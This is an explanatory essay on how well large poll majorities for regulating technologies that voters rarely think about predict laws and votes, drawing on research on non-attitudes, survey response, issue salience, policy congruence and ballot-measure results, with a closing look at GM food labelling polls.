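# How well poll majorities on technologies most voters rarely think about predict political action

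## What a poll majority measures and what it leaves out

Opinion polls estimate how a population would answer a question a pollster has written. Polls on regulating technology often have lopsided results. Large majorities of Americans have said they want labels on genetically modified (GM) food, tighter rules for companies that hold personal data and, more recently, government regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these people seldom think about any of these subjects.

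An 80% majority for regulating something the public rarely thinks about means that four in five people, when given a particular question, chose a particular answer. The figure is fairly solid, since a decent sample gets within a few points of the true one. But it doesn't show whether those people had a view before they were polled, or whether they will act on it when they vote. Political scientists and psychologists have studied both questions since the 1950s, mostly on issues unrelated to technology.

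### Opinions that people make up on the spot

Between 1956 and 1960 the Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan interviewed the same sample of American adults three times, about two years apart. This design, called a panel, shows whether individuals keep their answers, which a steady national percentage in ordinary polls can hide. Philip Converse, a political scientist at the center, compared the panel's replies on subjects such as foreign aid, school desegregation and job guarantees. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

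Converse had reasons to doubt that many of these respondents had changed their minds. Smith (1981) sets them out in *Nonattitudes*, a review of this research. The national totals barely moved, so millions of people changing their minds in one direction would have had to offset millions changing in the other almost exactly. The 1956 answers also predicted the 1960 answers about as well as the 1958 answers did. If people had really been changing their minds, their views would have drifted over time, and the more recent answers should have predicted better.

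Converse proposed a starker explanation, the "black-and-white" model, in which some people hold a fixed opinion on an issue and everyone else answers more or less at random. Under this model, anyone who switched sides between the 1956 and 1958 interviews was guessing, so their 1958 answer should have no relation to their answer in the third interview, in 1960. People who gave the same answer twice include both real opinion-holders and guessers who happened to repeat themselves, and the number of switchers determines the share of each. The prediction matched the data almost perfectly on one item, whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. It matched less closely on the others, which Converse attributed to a small group of people who had genuinely changed their minds.

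The random answers came to be known as non-attitudes, which are answers that people without an opinion make up when asked. The interviewers had not pressed anyone to answer. In 1956 they introduced the policy questions by saying "we don't expect everyone to have an opinion," but many people without one answered anyway.

Converse argued that on any one issue only a limited group, which he called the issue public, holds real opinions, and that only this group writes letters to the editor or changes its vote over the issue. None of the eight issue publics he sketched was a clear majority of the electorate, and the one for power and housing was under 20%. The same well-informed people did not fill all of them, and someone who cared about race policy might ignore foreign aid. Respondents who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers on it, nearly as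 steady as party loyalty.

Christopher Achen reanalysed the same interviews in 1975 and concluded that the instability came mostly from vaguely worded questions, which a person with a settled view might answer differently from one interview to the next. Robert Erikson rejected the literal two-group model in 1979. Smith finds substantial evidence of made-up answers, but he sees a continuum from people with no idea what the question is about, through those with weak or confused feelings, to those with settled views. A continuum is more plausible than two separate groups, and it fits technology better, because most people have heard of the technology in question and have some feeling about it.

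Whatever the cause, people often give different answers when asked the same poll question again. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) looked at a 1980 panel that was asked the same questions in January and June. On relations with Russia and the level of government services, 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

A blunter way to catch made-up answers is to ask about a law that doesn't exist. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with repealing a fictional law. Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion* gives the wording as "Some people say that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed." Smith reports that 33% of a sample from the Cincinnati area took a side. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser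 asked about two real laws so obscure that almost nobody could have known them, and 26% to 31% of a national sample offered an opinion.

Many people who gave opinions on obscure laws were guessing at what the laws meant. Respondents took the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation, for an anti-inflation measure and supported it because they disliked inflation. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found the same in Britain. People who answered questions about non-existent policies worked out what the policy probably was, then judged it through party loyalty and the political arguments of the day. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to do this, while those who knew more about politics were less likely.

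Answers largely follow party loyalty when the question includes an elite cue, meaning a signal from a party, leader or trusted group about which side to take. HuffPost's *Beware* covers a 2013 online repeat of Bishop's question about repealing a law that did not exist. With the neutral "some people say" wording and an "unsure" button, 15% gave an opinion. When the pollsters attributed the repeal proposal to President Obama, 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. When they attributed it to Republicans in Congress, 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans.

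Pollsters can partly remedy this by giving people an explicit way to decline. In one of Bishop's experiments, the option "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share with an opinion on the fictitious act from 24% to 4%. On real issues, Schuman and Presser found that offering "don't know" typically raised the share who chose it by 20 to 25 points. So the first thing to check in any technology poll is whether people had a comfortable way to decline. If they didn't, some of the majority probably gave an opinion out of politeness.

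Someone with no view of a privacy bill may still have a firm view of large companies, and their answer about the bill will reflect it. Something similar probably explains the large majorities that have endorsed mandatory labels on food containing DNA. Because distrust of companies is stable, a majority based on it can stay the same size in poll after poll, but it is a poor guide to what people will think once someone explains what the bill does.

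### How an answer takes shape

The political scientist John Zaller gave the best-known account of where survey answers come from, in the 1992 article with Stanley Feldman and at greater length in his book of the same year, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. The book's model is called Receive-Accept-Sample, after its steps.

People who pay more attention to politics receive more political messages, such as arguments, news items and statements by leaders. They resist a message that clashes with their values or party only if they know enough to notice the clash, so people who follow politics loosely accept arguments from both sides. Whatever they accept stays in memory as a consideration, Zaller's word for any reason to favour one side over the other. When an interviewer asks for an opinion, respondents average the considerations that come to mind, and the ones they met most recently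 come first. On an issue they hardly ever think about, only one may come to mind.

Zaller and Feldman tested this by interviewing 457 people in May 1987 and 360 of them again in June. Half the sample answered policy questions in the normal way and then reported what had gone through their minds. The other half had to talk through the issue before answering. About 75% of the people who talked first showed some sign of conflict, such as remarks on both sides, compared with 36% to 48% of those who answered first. Among those who answered first, the balance of a person's remarks correlated at about 0.7 with their answer. Zaller and Feldman concede that this correlation cannot prove that the thoughts caused the answers, and people who have just picked a side may well produce reasons to match.

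One respondent, a teacher, told the interviewer in May that the country faced an educational crisis and that government should spend more. In June the teacher wanted spending cut because government had grown too big, and never mentioned schools. The teacher spoke with conviction both times but had a different consideration foremost in mind, so it would be odd to call this a non-attitude.

A small calculation shows how people like this can add up to a steady majority. If every voter carries five considerations about regulating some technology, four in favour and one against, and answers from whichever comes to mind first, every poll will find about 80% support. Yet any one voter will give the same answer in two interviews only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If opponents then run a campaign that gives each voter three new reasons against, the tally becomes four to four and support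 falls to 50%, although nobody has given up a reason for regulation. The numbers are invented and real voters differ from one another, but the mechanism requires only that voters have so far heard mostly from one side.

The same mechanism explains effects of question order and wording that look like trickery. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37% of one half of the sample were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. Interviewers first asked the other half whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, which most people favoured. That question made them think about fairness, and 73% were then willing to admit communist reporters. Wording can also change answers, though not reliably. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) reframed questions in four issue areas, and support shifted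 in two of them.

Poll answers depend on what the question brings to mind, and one-sided questions influence them most directly, whether or not the pollster means to. A question about support for stronger safety rules makes respondents think of safety, but not of cost, delay or which agency would write the rules. They have to come up with objections themselves, and on an unfamiliar technology they rarely have one ready.

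Poll majorities can also reflect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. Schuman and Presser asked part of a national sample whether individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 60% agreed. They asked another part whether social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and about 57% agreed. Because people were randomly assigned to the two groups, at least 17% would apparently have agreed with both statements, which contradict each other. Most questions about regulation ask people to approve a proposal, and when people have little else to go on, part of their approval may come from the form of the question. The size of that part varies, and nobody can determine it from a single poll. A pollster can estimate it by reversing the statement or by making people choose between two positions.

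### Strength and salience

Some majority opinions are weakly held, but others survive decades of argument and lead people to protest. Psychologists call this difference attitude strength. In 1995, Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty gave the standard definition of strong attitudes as those that are "durable and impactful." *Attitude Strength* (Petty, Siev and Briñol, 2023) explains that durable attitudes persist over time and resist attack, and impactful ones shape a person's other judgements, handling of new information and behaviour.

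Strong attitudes are defined by their consequences, so researchers need indicators to identify them in advance. The usual ones include how certain people are, how important the issue is to them, how much they know, how much they have thought about it and how far their feelings conflict. A newer one is whether they see the issue as a question of right and wrong. These indicators do not all rise and fall together, and Petty and colleagues keep to the older conclusion that each is distinct from the others. A poll that finds people "very certain" therefore doesn't show that the issue is important to them.

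People can become more certain of an opinion without thinking more about it. In an experiment that Petty and colleagues describe, students read arguments for a new university internet policy and then took a quiz that was either very easy or very hard. The researchers told them that the score reflected how much thought they had given the arguments. Students who took the easy quiz became more certain of their opinion and more willing to act on it, although they had thought no more about the arguments than the others.

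Few studies have compared many indicators of attitude strength in the same people. *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability* (Conner, Wilding and Norman, 2022) compared eight. The researchers surveyed 477 British adults three times, a month apart, from December 2020, about protective behaviours against Covid-19 such as wearing face coverings and keeping a distance. Taken singly, every indicator except the amount of thought was associated with more stable attitudes. Behaviour was harder to predict. When all eight were analysed together, only two still distinguished the people whose behaviour matched their attitudes: how important the behaviour was to them, and how closely their feelings about it agreed with their beliefs. Once the researchers also allowed for how stable each attitude was, only importance did.

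That is the best reason to ask about importance rather than certainty or knowledge. The result should hold less strongly in politics, however, because someone who thinks masks matter can put one on the same day, while someone who thinks AI regulation matters has to wait for an election, find candidates who differ on it, and weigh it against everything else they differ on.

Salience is how much an issue, in competition with others, is on people's minds and counts in their political choices, whichever side they take. Someone can hold a strong, well-informed opinion on data privacy and still base every vote on the price of groceries.

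Pollsters measure salience either by asking people to name the country's most important problem in their own words (an open-ended question) or by having them choose from a list (a closed question), and the two methods give very different results. In 1987 Schuman and Jacqueline Scott published an experiment that used four problems few people bring up unprompted: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. When people answered in their own words, about 2% named any of the four. When the question listed the four and let people name a different problem if they preferred, about 60% chose one from the list. Much of the apparent public concern in a closed question therefore comes from the list itself, and people will choose a listed technology that they would never have named themselves.

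The open-ended question has its own flaw. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien objected in 2005 that "most important problem" mixes how important an issue is to people with how much of a problem it is at the moment. Voters hardly stop caring about the economy in a boom, but far fewer name it as a problem then than in a recession. In the same way, a technology could matter to many voters and get almost no mentions because nothing has gone wrong yet. Mentions would jump after an accident, and an analyst might mistake the new worry for a rise in the technology's importance to voters. Respondents also usually name only one or two problems, so the answers can miss an issue that ranks third for half the country. Open-ended answers are still the better guide to what voters will have in mind on their own at the ballot box, where nobody reads them a list of technologies, but a low figure is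 weaker evidence of indifference than it first seems.

### Soft opinion and low-priority opinion

A poll majority can fail to become law because the opinion behind it is soft or because it is low-priority, and campaigners on the losing side tend to confuse the two. Soft opinion changes when people hear the other side, and non-attitudes are its extreme form. People with a low-priority opinion keep it through repeated polls and any amount of argument, but don't vote, donate or contact anyone over it.

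Researchers test for soft opinion by seeing how people respond to counterarguments, either in a survey experiment that gives some respondents the case against or in a real campaign where both sides spend money. Panels, which interview the same people more than once, also help because they show individuals changing their answers even when the total stays the same. But Achen argued that a person with a steady view can give inconsistent answers to a vague question, so panel results need careful interpretation. The case for softness is strong if support collapses under counterargument and the same people also change their answers between interviews.

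Neither method would screen out low-priority opinion. The only real test is whether people turn out, give money, write to officials or choose a different candidate because of the issue. Asking them whether they would is a poor substitute. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) looked back on his own model after twenty years and was troubled by this problem. Gabriel Lenz had shown that presidents and presidential candidates can get their supporters to adopt their positions on major issues, but that the supporters then give those positions little weight when they vote. "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it," Zaller wrote. He thought he had explained many survey answers but fewer of the opinions that matter politically.

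The behavioural test also has a weakness, because people can act on an issue only when someone offers them a choice on it. If both candidates in a race favour regulation, or both avoid the subject, voters who care will look exactly like voters who do not. A ballot measure avoids this problem because citizens vote on the proposal itself. It also brings out the counterarguments, which makes it a good test of how soft support is. It is a poor test of priority, since marking one more box takes little extra effort for someone already voting.

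Why low priority can defeat even a very large majority is a matter of arithmetic. A politician who wants to win does not need to know how many people are on each side of an issue so much as how many votes would move because of it. For each side,

votes at stake = share of voters on that side × share of that side who would switch their vote over the issue.

Suppose 80% of voters favour a proposal and 20% oppose it, and that 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would switch their vote over it. The supporters who would switch make up 0.80 × 0.02 = 1.6% of the electorate, and the opponents who would switch make up 0.20 × 0.10 = 2.0%. A candidate who sides with the 80% therefore loses votes on balance, so a fully informed politician who cared only about winning votes would side with the 20%.

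The idea comes from research on issue intensity, and the political scientist Seth Hill develops it in his book *Frustrated Majorities* (2022). In his account, politicians do not know directly how much voters care, so they watch who makes the effort to attend meetings, give money or volunteer. A small group can show that it cares a great deal by making that effort, and candidates competing for votes may then rationally side with it against the majority. The voters who switch their votes over the issue are Converse's issue public. On many technologies, its most active members are those with a direct stake, such as companies that would bear the cost of a rule or neighbours of a proposed site.

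In the formula, soft opinion affects the shares and low priority affects the switching rates. If counterarguments move 20 points from support to opposition, and the converts keep their 2% switching rate, supporters have 0.60 × 0.02 = 1.2% at stake, while opponents have their original 2.0% plus 0.4% from the converts. With an 80–20 split, the two sides tie when the majority's switching rate is a quarter of the minority's, here 2.5%. The majority therefore loses at 2% and wins at 3%, even if opinion stays at 80–20.

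The political outcome can depend on small differences in how many voters would switch their vote over an issue. These rates are very hard to measure and can change quickly after a scandal or an accident. Politicians seem to know this. Zaller gives the case of John F. Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would turn him out of office if South Vietnam fell to communism. Polls at the time showed no such depth of feeling, but Kennedy acted as if it existed, and Zaller thinks he may well have been right. The political scientist V. O. Key used the term "latent opinion" for views that polls do not register but that an event could bring out. Politicians who expect a technology to produce such an event have a reason to side with the poll majority even when the minority currently has more votes at stake.

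## How often policy follows majorities across many issues

A large majority can lose if its members rarely switch their votes over the issue. To estimate how often majorities do lose, political scientists since the 1970s have matched hundreds of poll questions with what governments did afterward. They mostly count cases of congruence, where the policy in force matches what the majority wants. Their results give a base rate for judging any one technology.

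### Matching polls with laws

*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) examined 357 cases in which American opinion had clearly moved between 1935 and 1979, as measured by poll questions repeated in identical words. By a year later, policy had moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of the cases and in the opposite direction in 22%, and it had not moved in 33%. So when policy changed, it moved with opinion about two times in three. The match was closest for large, lasting shifts on salient issues. According to Wikisum's *Page and Shapiro*, a set of old graduate-school notes, the two judged salience by how few respondents answered "don't know".

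Checking whether policy moves in the same direction as public opinion is a lenient test. If support for a rule rises from 20% to 35% and the government tightens the rule slightly, the case counts as a match even though most people still oppose the rule. The test also leaves out a majority that stays at 80% for ten years, because opinion hasn't changed, and many majorities for regulating technology are similarly stable.

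Alan Monroe, another political scientist, tested more directly whether majorities got what they wanted. He took national poll questions about proposed changes in federal policy and checked whether each outcome matched the majority's preference. In the 1960s and 1970s it did 63% of the time, which Gilens (2012), in *Affluence and Influence*, describes as only modest consistency. From 1980 to 1993, across more than 500 issues, the figure was 55%. In that period, majorities that opposed change got their way about 70% of the time, and majorities that wanted change about 45%. People who want a new technology regulated are asking for change, so the 45% figure applies to them.

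In 2012, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips examined this question in the American states. National polls include too few people from states like Wyoming or Vermont to measure opinion there, so Lax and Phillips used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). This method pools many national polls, estimates how opinion varies by state and by traits such as age, race and education, and then weights those estimates by each state's census figures. They compared the results with each state's law on 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education. Policy matched the majority 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

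Still, the more support a policy had in a state, the likelier the state was to have adopted it. Both findings can be true. Suppose every state adopted a policy as soon as 65% of its residents favoured it. The states with the policy would always be those where support was highest, but every state with support between 50% and 65% would lack a policy that its majority wanted. Lax and Phillips also found that states matched their majorities more often on salient issues, which they identified by newspaper coverage. A study of European countries modelled on theirs found that policy matched majority opinion somewhat more often, 63% of the time, according to *Responding to whom?*, a later experiment on how decision-makers weigh voters against interest groups.

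Individual legislators' votes match majority opinion slightly more often than the laws they produce do. Instead of polls, Matsusaka (2024) used referendums in which citizens had gathered enough signatures to force a public vote on a law the legislature had just passed. He compared the majority vote in each district with 4,094 votes that legislators had cast on 32 such laws in nine states. Legislators had voted with their district's majority 66% of the time. This figure may be lower than for routine business because people disliked these laws enough to challenge them.

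A bill can fail even when most legislators side with the public majority. The Trace (2022), a news site that covers gun violence, reported that for more than two decades polls had found 80% to 90% of Americans in favour of background checks on all gun sales. In 2013 a bill to extend the checks won 54 votes in the US Senate but failed because it needed 60 to end debate. A majority can therefore lose even if its members hold their view firmly and vote on it, because a minority can stop a bill at many points in the law-making process.

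Matsusaka found in separate work that policy matches majority opinion more often in states where citizens can bypass the legislature by putting proposals on the ballot. The difference is small when opinion is divided and very large when it is one-sided. Lax and Phillips found no such effect across their 39 policies, so the evidence that direct votes bring policy closer to majority opinion is mixed.

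### Average citizens, the affluent and interest groups

The best-known study in this literature, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014), is about whose opinions influence policy. It uses 1,779 questions about proposed federal policy changes, from polls between 1981 and 2002 that recorded respondents' incomes. For each proposal, Gilens and Page estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, tallied the positions of 43 powerful lobbying groups, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

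Considered separately, the positions of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups all predicted whether a policy was adopted. When Gilens and Page put all three into a single model, the effect of middle-income people's support fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the effect was 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. An effect of 1 would mean that going from the least to the most support raises the chance of adoption from 0% to 100%.

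Critics responded within a few years, using the same data. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien pointed out that majorities of the middle and the affluent agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir ran simulations and found that the model would greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income people even if they had a lot of it. When two groups want nearly the same things, a statistical model can't easily separate their effects, and it tends to attribute most of the influence to whichever group's preferences are measured more accurately. Peter Enns added that even where the groups' levels of support differ, they tend to rank proposals in much the same order, so a government that followed either group's ranking would adopt much the same policies.

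Gilens and Page replied to part of this by arguing that if average citizens get what they want only because richer people want it too, they are winning by luck, not influence. In a later answer to critics, reposted by the Election Law Blog, they again held that less well-off Americans have "essentially no influence" on policy. The argument matters a great deal for judging American democracy but much less for predicting whether a particular rule on technology will pass, because a proposal with 80% support usually has the support of the affluent too.

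None of the three critiques overturns the finding on interest groups. That finding bears directly on technology, since the companies a rule would cover have the most reason to lobby against it. In the data, when 80% of the public favoured a change in federal policy, it happened within four years about 43% of the time, which is more often than when the public was split.

### Issues that voters are not watching

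Studies that match poll questions with laws can cover only subjects that pollsters have asked about. The sociologist Paul Burstein argued in 2006 that this makes their estimates of how often policy follows majorities too high, because pollsters mostly ask about prominent issues, on which politicians have most to fear from ignoring the public. He instead drew a random sample of proposals before Congress and looked for polls about them. For many he found none. Legislators had no measured majority to follow on those proposals, and he thought most people probably had no opinion about them.

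Technology regulation falls in between. Pollsters ask about it, often because an advocacy group or a newspaper pays them to, but few voters follow it. The base rates of 45% to 55% come largely from better-known subjects, and Burstein's argument is a reason to lower them for technology. There is some evidence against lowering them. In a student thesis that compared opinion with state policies enacted between 2018 and 2022, Persano found that some technical, low-salience policies (Medicaid expansion and renewable-energy mandates) matched majority opinion more often than salient moral issues such as abortion. But Medicaid expansion, which extends public health insurance to more people on low incomes, is a doubtful example of an obscure issue because many states had fought over it for a decade.

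In his 2011 book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper explained why companies should have an advantage on issues that few voters notice. He studied the rules on hostile corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Billions depended on whether managers could block a buyer their board did not want, yet hardly any voters cared. Managers' organisations usually got the rules they preferred, whichever party was in government. No politician stood to gain from opposing them, legislators relied on their experts, they sat on the working groups that drafted the rules, and journalists tended to describe the subject in their terms.

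Managers lose some of this advantage when the public pays attention. Culpepper contrasted takeovers with executive pay, where anger at large bonuses gave politicians a reason to act against managers who were just as well organised. He attributed the difference to salience. On his account, a company has little to fear from an 80% poll majority if nobody will notice how legislators vote, but a scandal can make the same majority dangerous within weeks.

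Public attention may hurt technology companies less than it hurt the managers Culpepper first studied. In 2020 he and Kathleen Thelen argued that platforms such as Amazon and Uber have millions of customers who depend on them and will side with them if a rule threatens the service. A public fight can therefore help the company if it persuades people that they themselves would lose something.

### What happens to demand once a rule exists

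Even when a majority gets its law, its answers in polls may change afterwards. Christopher Wlezien gave the standard account in 1995, in an article called *The Public as Thermostat*. Most poll questions ask whether government should do more or less than it does now, and Wlezien treated the answer as a difference:

demand for more = the level of policy people want − the level they think they have.

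Public demand for regulation should work like a thermostat, which keeps the heat on until the room reaches the set temperature. People should ask for less additional regulation once they get some. Suppose someone would like regulation of a technology at 60 on a scale of 100 and sees it at 20, so their demand for more is 40. A new law that raises the level to 50 cuts that demand to 10, and one that raises it to 70 makes it negative, although the person has wanted 60 throughout. Wlezien tested the idea on American opinion about government spending and found the pattern for defence and for a group of social programmes. When spending went up, fewer people said that the government was spending too little. He also found that politicians raised or cut spending in response to what people had wanted the year before.

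A fall in the share of people who want "more regulation" after a law passes is poor evidence that they regret the law, since the share would also fall if they were satisfied. But satisfied people stop pressing for regulation, while the companies the law covers keep pressing against it for as long as it costs them money. The law may therefore face its most determined opponents just when its supporters have lost interest. If the law goes further than people want, the majority may ask for less regulation.

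Public opinion responds to policy like a thermostat only if people notice what the government has done. On an obscure subject they may not, and then demand for more rules stays at 80% after the rules have arrived. That majority will look durable, but politicians can't tell from it whether voters like the law. Mary Layton Atkinson, K. Elizabeth Coggins, James Stimson and Frank Baumgartner argued in 2021 that opinion behaves like a thermostat mainly on issues where the two American parties take opposite sides, because voters can then react against whoever is in power. On other issues they found slow drift in one direction or no clear pattern.

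### When majorities reach the ballot

Ballot measures show how poll majorities fare when citizens decide policy instead of legislators. Between 2014 and 2016, voters in four states decided on background checks for buyers of guns or ammunition, an idea with 80% to 90% support in national polls. Three of the measures passed, but all of the measures received far less support than in the polls. *National Polls, State Ballots Measure Different 'Public Opinions'* (Moore 2022) lists the votes beside the support that national polls implied in each state, which the political scientists Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw estimated with a model like the one Lax and Phillips used.

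| State and year | Support implied by polls | Voted yes | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2014 | 81% | 59% | 22 |
| California, 2016 (ammunition only) | 91% | 63% | 28 |
| Maine, 2016 | 83% | 48% | 35 |
| Nevada, 2016 | 86% | 50% | 36 |

Guns are an extreme case of a general pattern in which popular proposals tend to get less support on the ballot than in polls. Jonathan Robinson, of the Democratic-aligned data firm Catalist, worked with Warshaw and John Sides to match about 200 statewide measures since 1958 with estimates of state opinion on the same subjects. In an interview with Grossmann (2022), *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*, Robinson put the correlation between the two at 0.6 to 0.7, so polls help predict which measures will do well. But the more popular an idea was in polls, the more support it tended to lose on the ballot. This held for conservative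 proposals, such as requiring parental consent for abortions, as well as liberal ones. The gap between polls and votes was smallest where opinion was close to evenly divided.

Part of the shortfall arises because poll respondents judge an idea, while voters judge a legal text. Nevada's ballot question asked whether to amend "Chapter 202 of the Nevada Revised Statutes", and put the requirement in a long sentence about licensed dealers and transferees. Mellman, the pollster for the campaign in favour, reports in *Polls vs. initiative results* (2022) that his firm tested several versions of the ballot wording, all describing the same measure, and support varied by 25 points. He had a stake in blaming the wording, but he also reports that in hundreds of polls on initiatives, from taxes to abortion, he has never seen ballot language get as much support as the plain-English idea.

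The gap in Maine can be divided into two parts. *Vote on Question 3* (2016), a September poll of 509 likely voters about the measure itself, found 61% in favour, 33% against and 6% undecided. By then 22 of the 35 points had been lost, and the other 13 were lost in the last two months of the campaign. The division is approximate, since the poll could easily be off by four points and the campaign had started before September, but it suggests that most of the shortfall came from asking actual voters about an actual law.

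Some voters also hesitate to change a law when they are in doubt, which political scientists call status quo bias. Robinson, Warshaw and Sides (2023) tested for it in *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?* In May 2022, they surveyed about 6,000 people on background checks, parental consent for abortion, marijuana and the expansion of Medicaid. One group got a standard poll question, another a version stressing that the proposal would change current law, and a third the language of a real ballot measure. Mentioning the change generally lowered support, mostly among people who were unsure or only mildly in favour, and on some issues the ballot language lowered it as much. But the effect was smaller than the gap between polls and ballot results, and sometimes went the wrong way, so they concluded that status quo bias explains only some of the difference. The same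 caution may have helped opponents of building in the 2026 local votes on data centres.

The campaign gives doubtful voters reasons to say no. In Maine, opponents focused on how the law would affect people who lend guns to friends. In a television advertisement, a county sheriff said that background checks were already law and that the measure would turn law-abiding people into criminals, the Bangor Daily News (2016) reported. In Nevada, according to Mellman, opponents claimed that lending a gun to a niece on a hunting trip would be a crime. The measure specifically exempted that, but the claim still moved votes. Arguments like these expose weak support by attacking a detail that poll respondents were unlikely to have considered, rather than the popular idea itself.

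Spending explains less of the shortfall than one might expect. Supporters in Maine outspent opponents by more than five to one, according to NRA-ILA (2019), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, which opposed the measure and put its own spending at $1.18 million. In Nevada the same organisation spent more than $6.6 million, according to *In Night of Electoral Surprises, Gun Safety Ballot Measures Prevail* (2016), a statement from Moms Demand Action, which was on the other side. Yet the shortfall was almost identical in the two states. Opposition spending does matter on some subjects, including health. A Washington University in St. Louis study of 448 statewide measures from 2010 to 2024 found that health measures passed more often than others but were especially sensitive to such spending, according to WashU's *Health-related ballot measures more likely to pass*. It probably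 takes a certain amount of money to get an argument heard, and the opponents in Maine had enough.

Party loyalty is harder to separate from the other causes. Nate Cohn of the *New York Times* noticed that the background-check results looked much like the presidential vote in the same states. Moore corrected him on one point, pointing out that none of the 2016 gun measures did worse than Hillary Clinton. Washington's did 17 points better, though it was about taking guns from people judged dangerous. Still, Robinson notes that Maine's gun vote followed the presidential vote more closely than the congressional vote did. In the September poll, 92% of Clinton's supporters and 30% of Donald Trump's were in favour. In Nevada, Mellman had warned his clients that more than half the electorate were Republicans, gun owners or both. Republican leaders there opposed the measure, which led voters to treat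 a question about paperwork as one about identity.

Most polls interview adults, including those who don't vote. Morris (2021), in *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling*, points out that American adults as a group are somewhat more liberal than the people who vote. This difference would make polls overstate support for liberal measures, but it would not explain why popular conservative measures fall short too. The Maine poll also offers no sign that turnout defeated the measure, because support was higher among people certain to vote than among the rest. However, the less certain group had only 47 people.

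A more recent vote in Maine supports the idea that the contents of a measure matter most. Requiring voters to show photo identification is popular in national polls, and voters approved eight of ten ballot measures on it between 2004 and 2024. In November 2025, Maine's version lost with 36% of the vote. It would also have limited each town to one drop box for ballots and stopped older and disabled voters from receiving absentee ballots automatically, according to Ballotpedia News' *Maine rejects Question 1 by the widest margin*. Its supporters blamed the wording chosen by the secretary of state, a Democrat, The Maine Monitor reported. *All or Nothing* (2026) suggests another reason. Its survey experiment used three real measures from 2022 that each contained several provisions, and found that people gave the parts they disliked extra weight in deciding on the whole. The effect was strongest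 on the measure that was most complex and least divided by party, and technology laws are often complex and not sharply divided by party.

Some large poll majorities do hold up when people vote. The Fulcrum argues that polls match ballot results on many subjects, and cites a Maine measure against foreign spending in elections that won 86% of the vote, compared with 79% support in an earlier national survey. Few groups had a reason to campaign for foreign governments' right to spend money on American elections, so voters heard little from the other side. The survey also came from the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland, which usually briefs respondents and shows them arguments for and against a proposal before they answer. People who have already heard the objections have less reason to change their minds when a campaign repeats them.

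## GM food labelling: 90% in the polls, defeat at the ballot

GM food labelling is an unusually direct test of whether poll majorities predict votes, because people in several American states have voted on it. Genetic modification means altering the DNA of a plant or animal in a laboratory, for example so that a crop resists insects or survives a weedkiller. Companies began selling GM seed in the mid-1990s, and American farmers quickly adopted it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered the foods safe and did not require a label, and campaigners have tried to get one ever since.

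### What nine in ten people agreed to

In a 2013 *New York Times* poll, 93% of respondents said that foods with GM ingredients should be identified as such. Three-quarters were also concerned about GM ingredients in their food, mostly because of possible effects on health, according to GMWatch's *93% of Americans want GM labeling* (2013), a repost of the newspaper's article. *US polls on GE food labeling*, compiled by the Center for Food Safety, which campaigns for labels, lists similar results from *Consumer Reports* (95% in 2008 and 92% in 2014) and from Reuters and National Public Radio (93% in 2010). Some entries on the list look like website polls that any reader could answer, but the better surveys had similar results.

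The figure falls when people can choose a neutral answer. In a December 2014 Associated Press-GfK poll that offered one, 66% favoured mandatory labels, 7% opposed them and 24% were neutral, as PBS's *Poll finds Americans support GMO food labeling* reports. So perhaps a quarter of the public had been supporting labels only because they had no neutral option. Few of them actually opposed labels. Even among people who said it was not important to them whether their food contained GM ingredients, only 20% opposed a requirement, and half were neutral.

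In *Public Perceptions of Labeling Genetically Modified Foods*, Hallman, Cuite and Morin (2013) of Rutgers University asked a national online sample about food labels in several ways. Before mentioning genetic modification, they asked an open question about what information people would like to see on labels that was not already there. Only 7% brought up genetic modification, about as many as wanted to know where the food was grown or processed, according to the university's *Most Americans Pay Little Attention to Genetically Modified Foods, Survey Says*. When the researchers asked directly whether the government should require labels on GM food, 73% said yes.

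A quarter of the same respondents had never heard of GM foods, and another 53% said they knew very little or nothing about them. Only 26% knew that the law did not already require a label, so some of the 73% may have thought they were endorsing the existing rules. When asked to rate kinds of label information, 59% called GM content very or extremely important, but about as many said the same of hormones, pesticides, antibiotics and whether the food came from the United States.

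Making people choose among labels should reveal more than letting them ask for every one. *Do Consumers Want Mandatory GMO Labeling?* reports a July 2013 survey by Jayson Lusk, an agricultural economist then at Oklahoma State University and at the time a critic of mandatory GM labels. Respondents had to pick exactly four of ten items that the government should require on packages. GM content came second, with 55%, behind added hormones and antibiotics and ahead of fat, calories and allergens. Lusk was surprised, and wondered whether people took the existing labels for granted. People evidently ranked GM content above other items when it was on the list, although hardly anyone would have named it unprompted.

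### Labels for food that contains DNA

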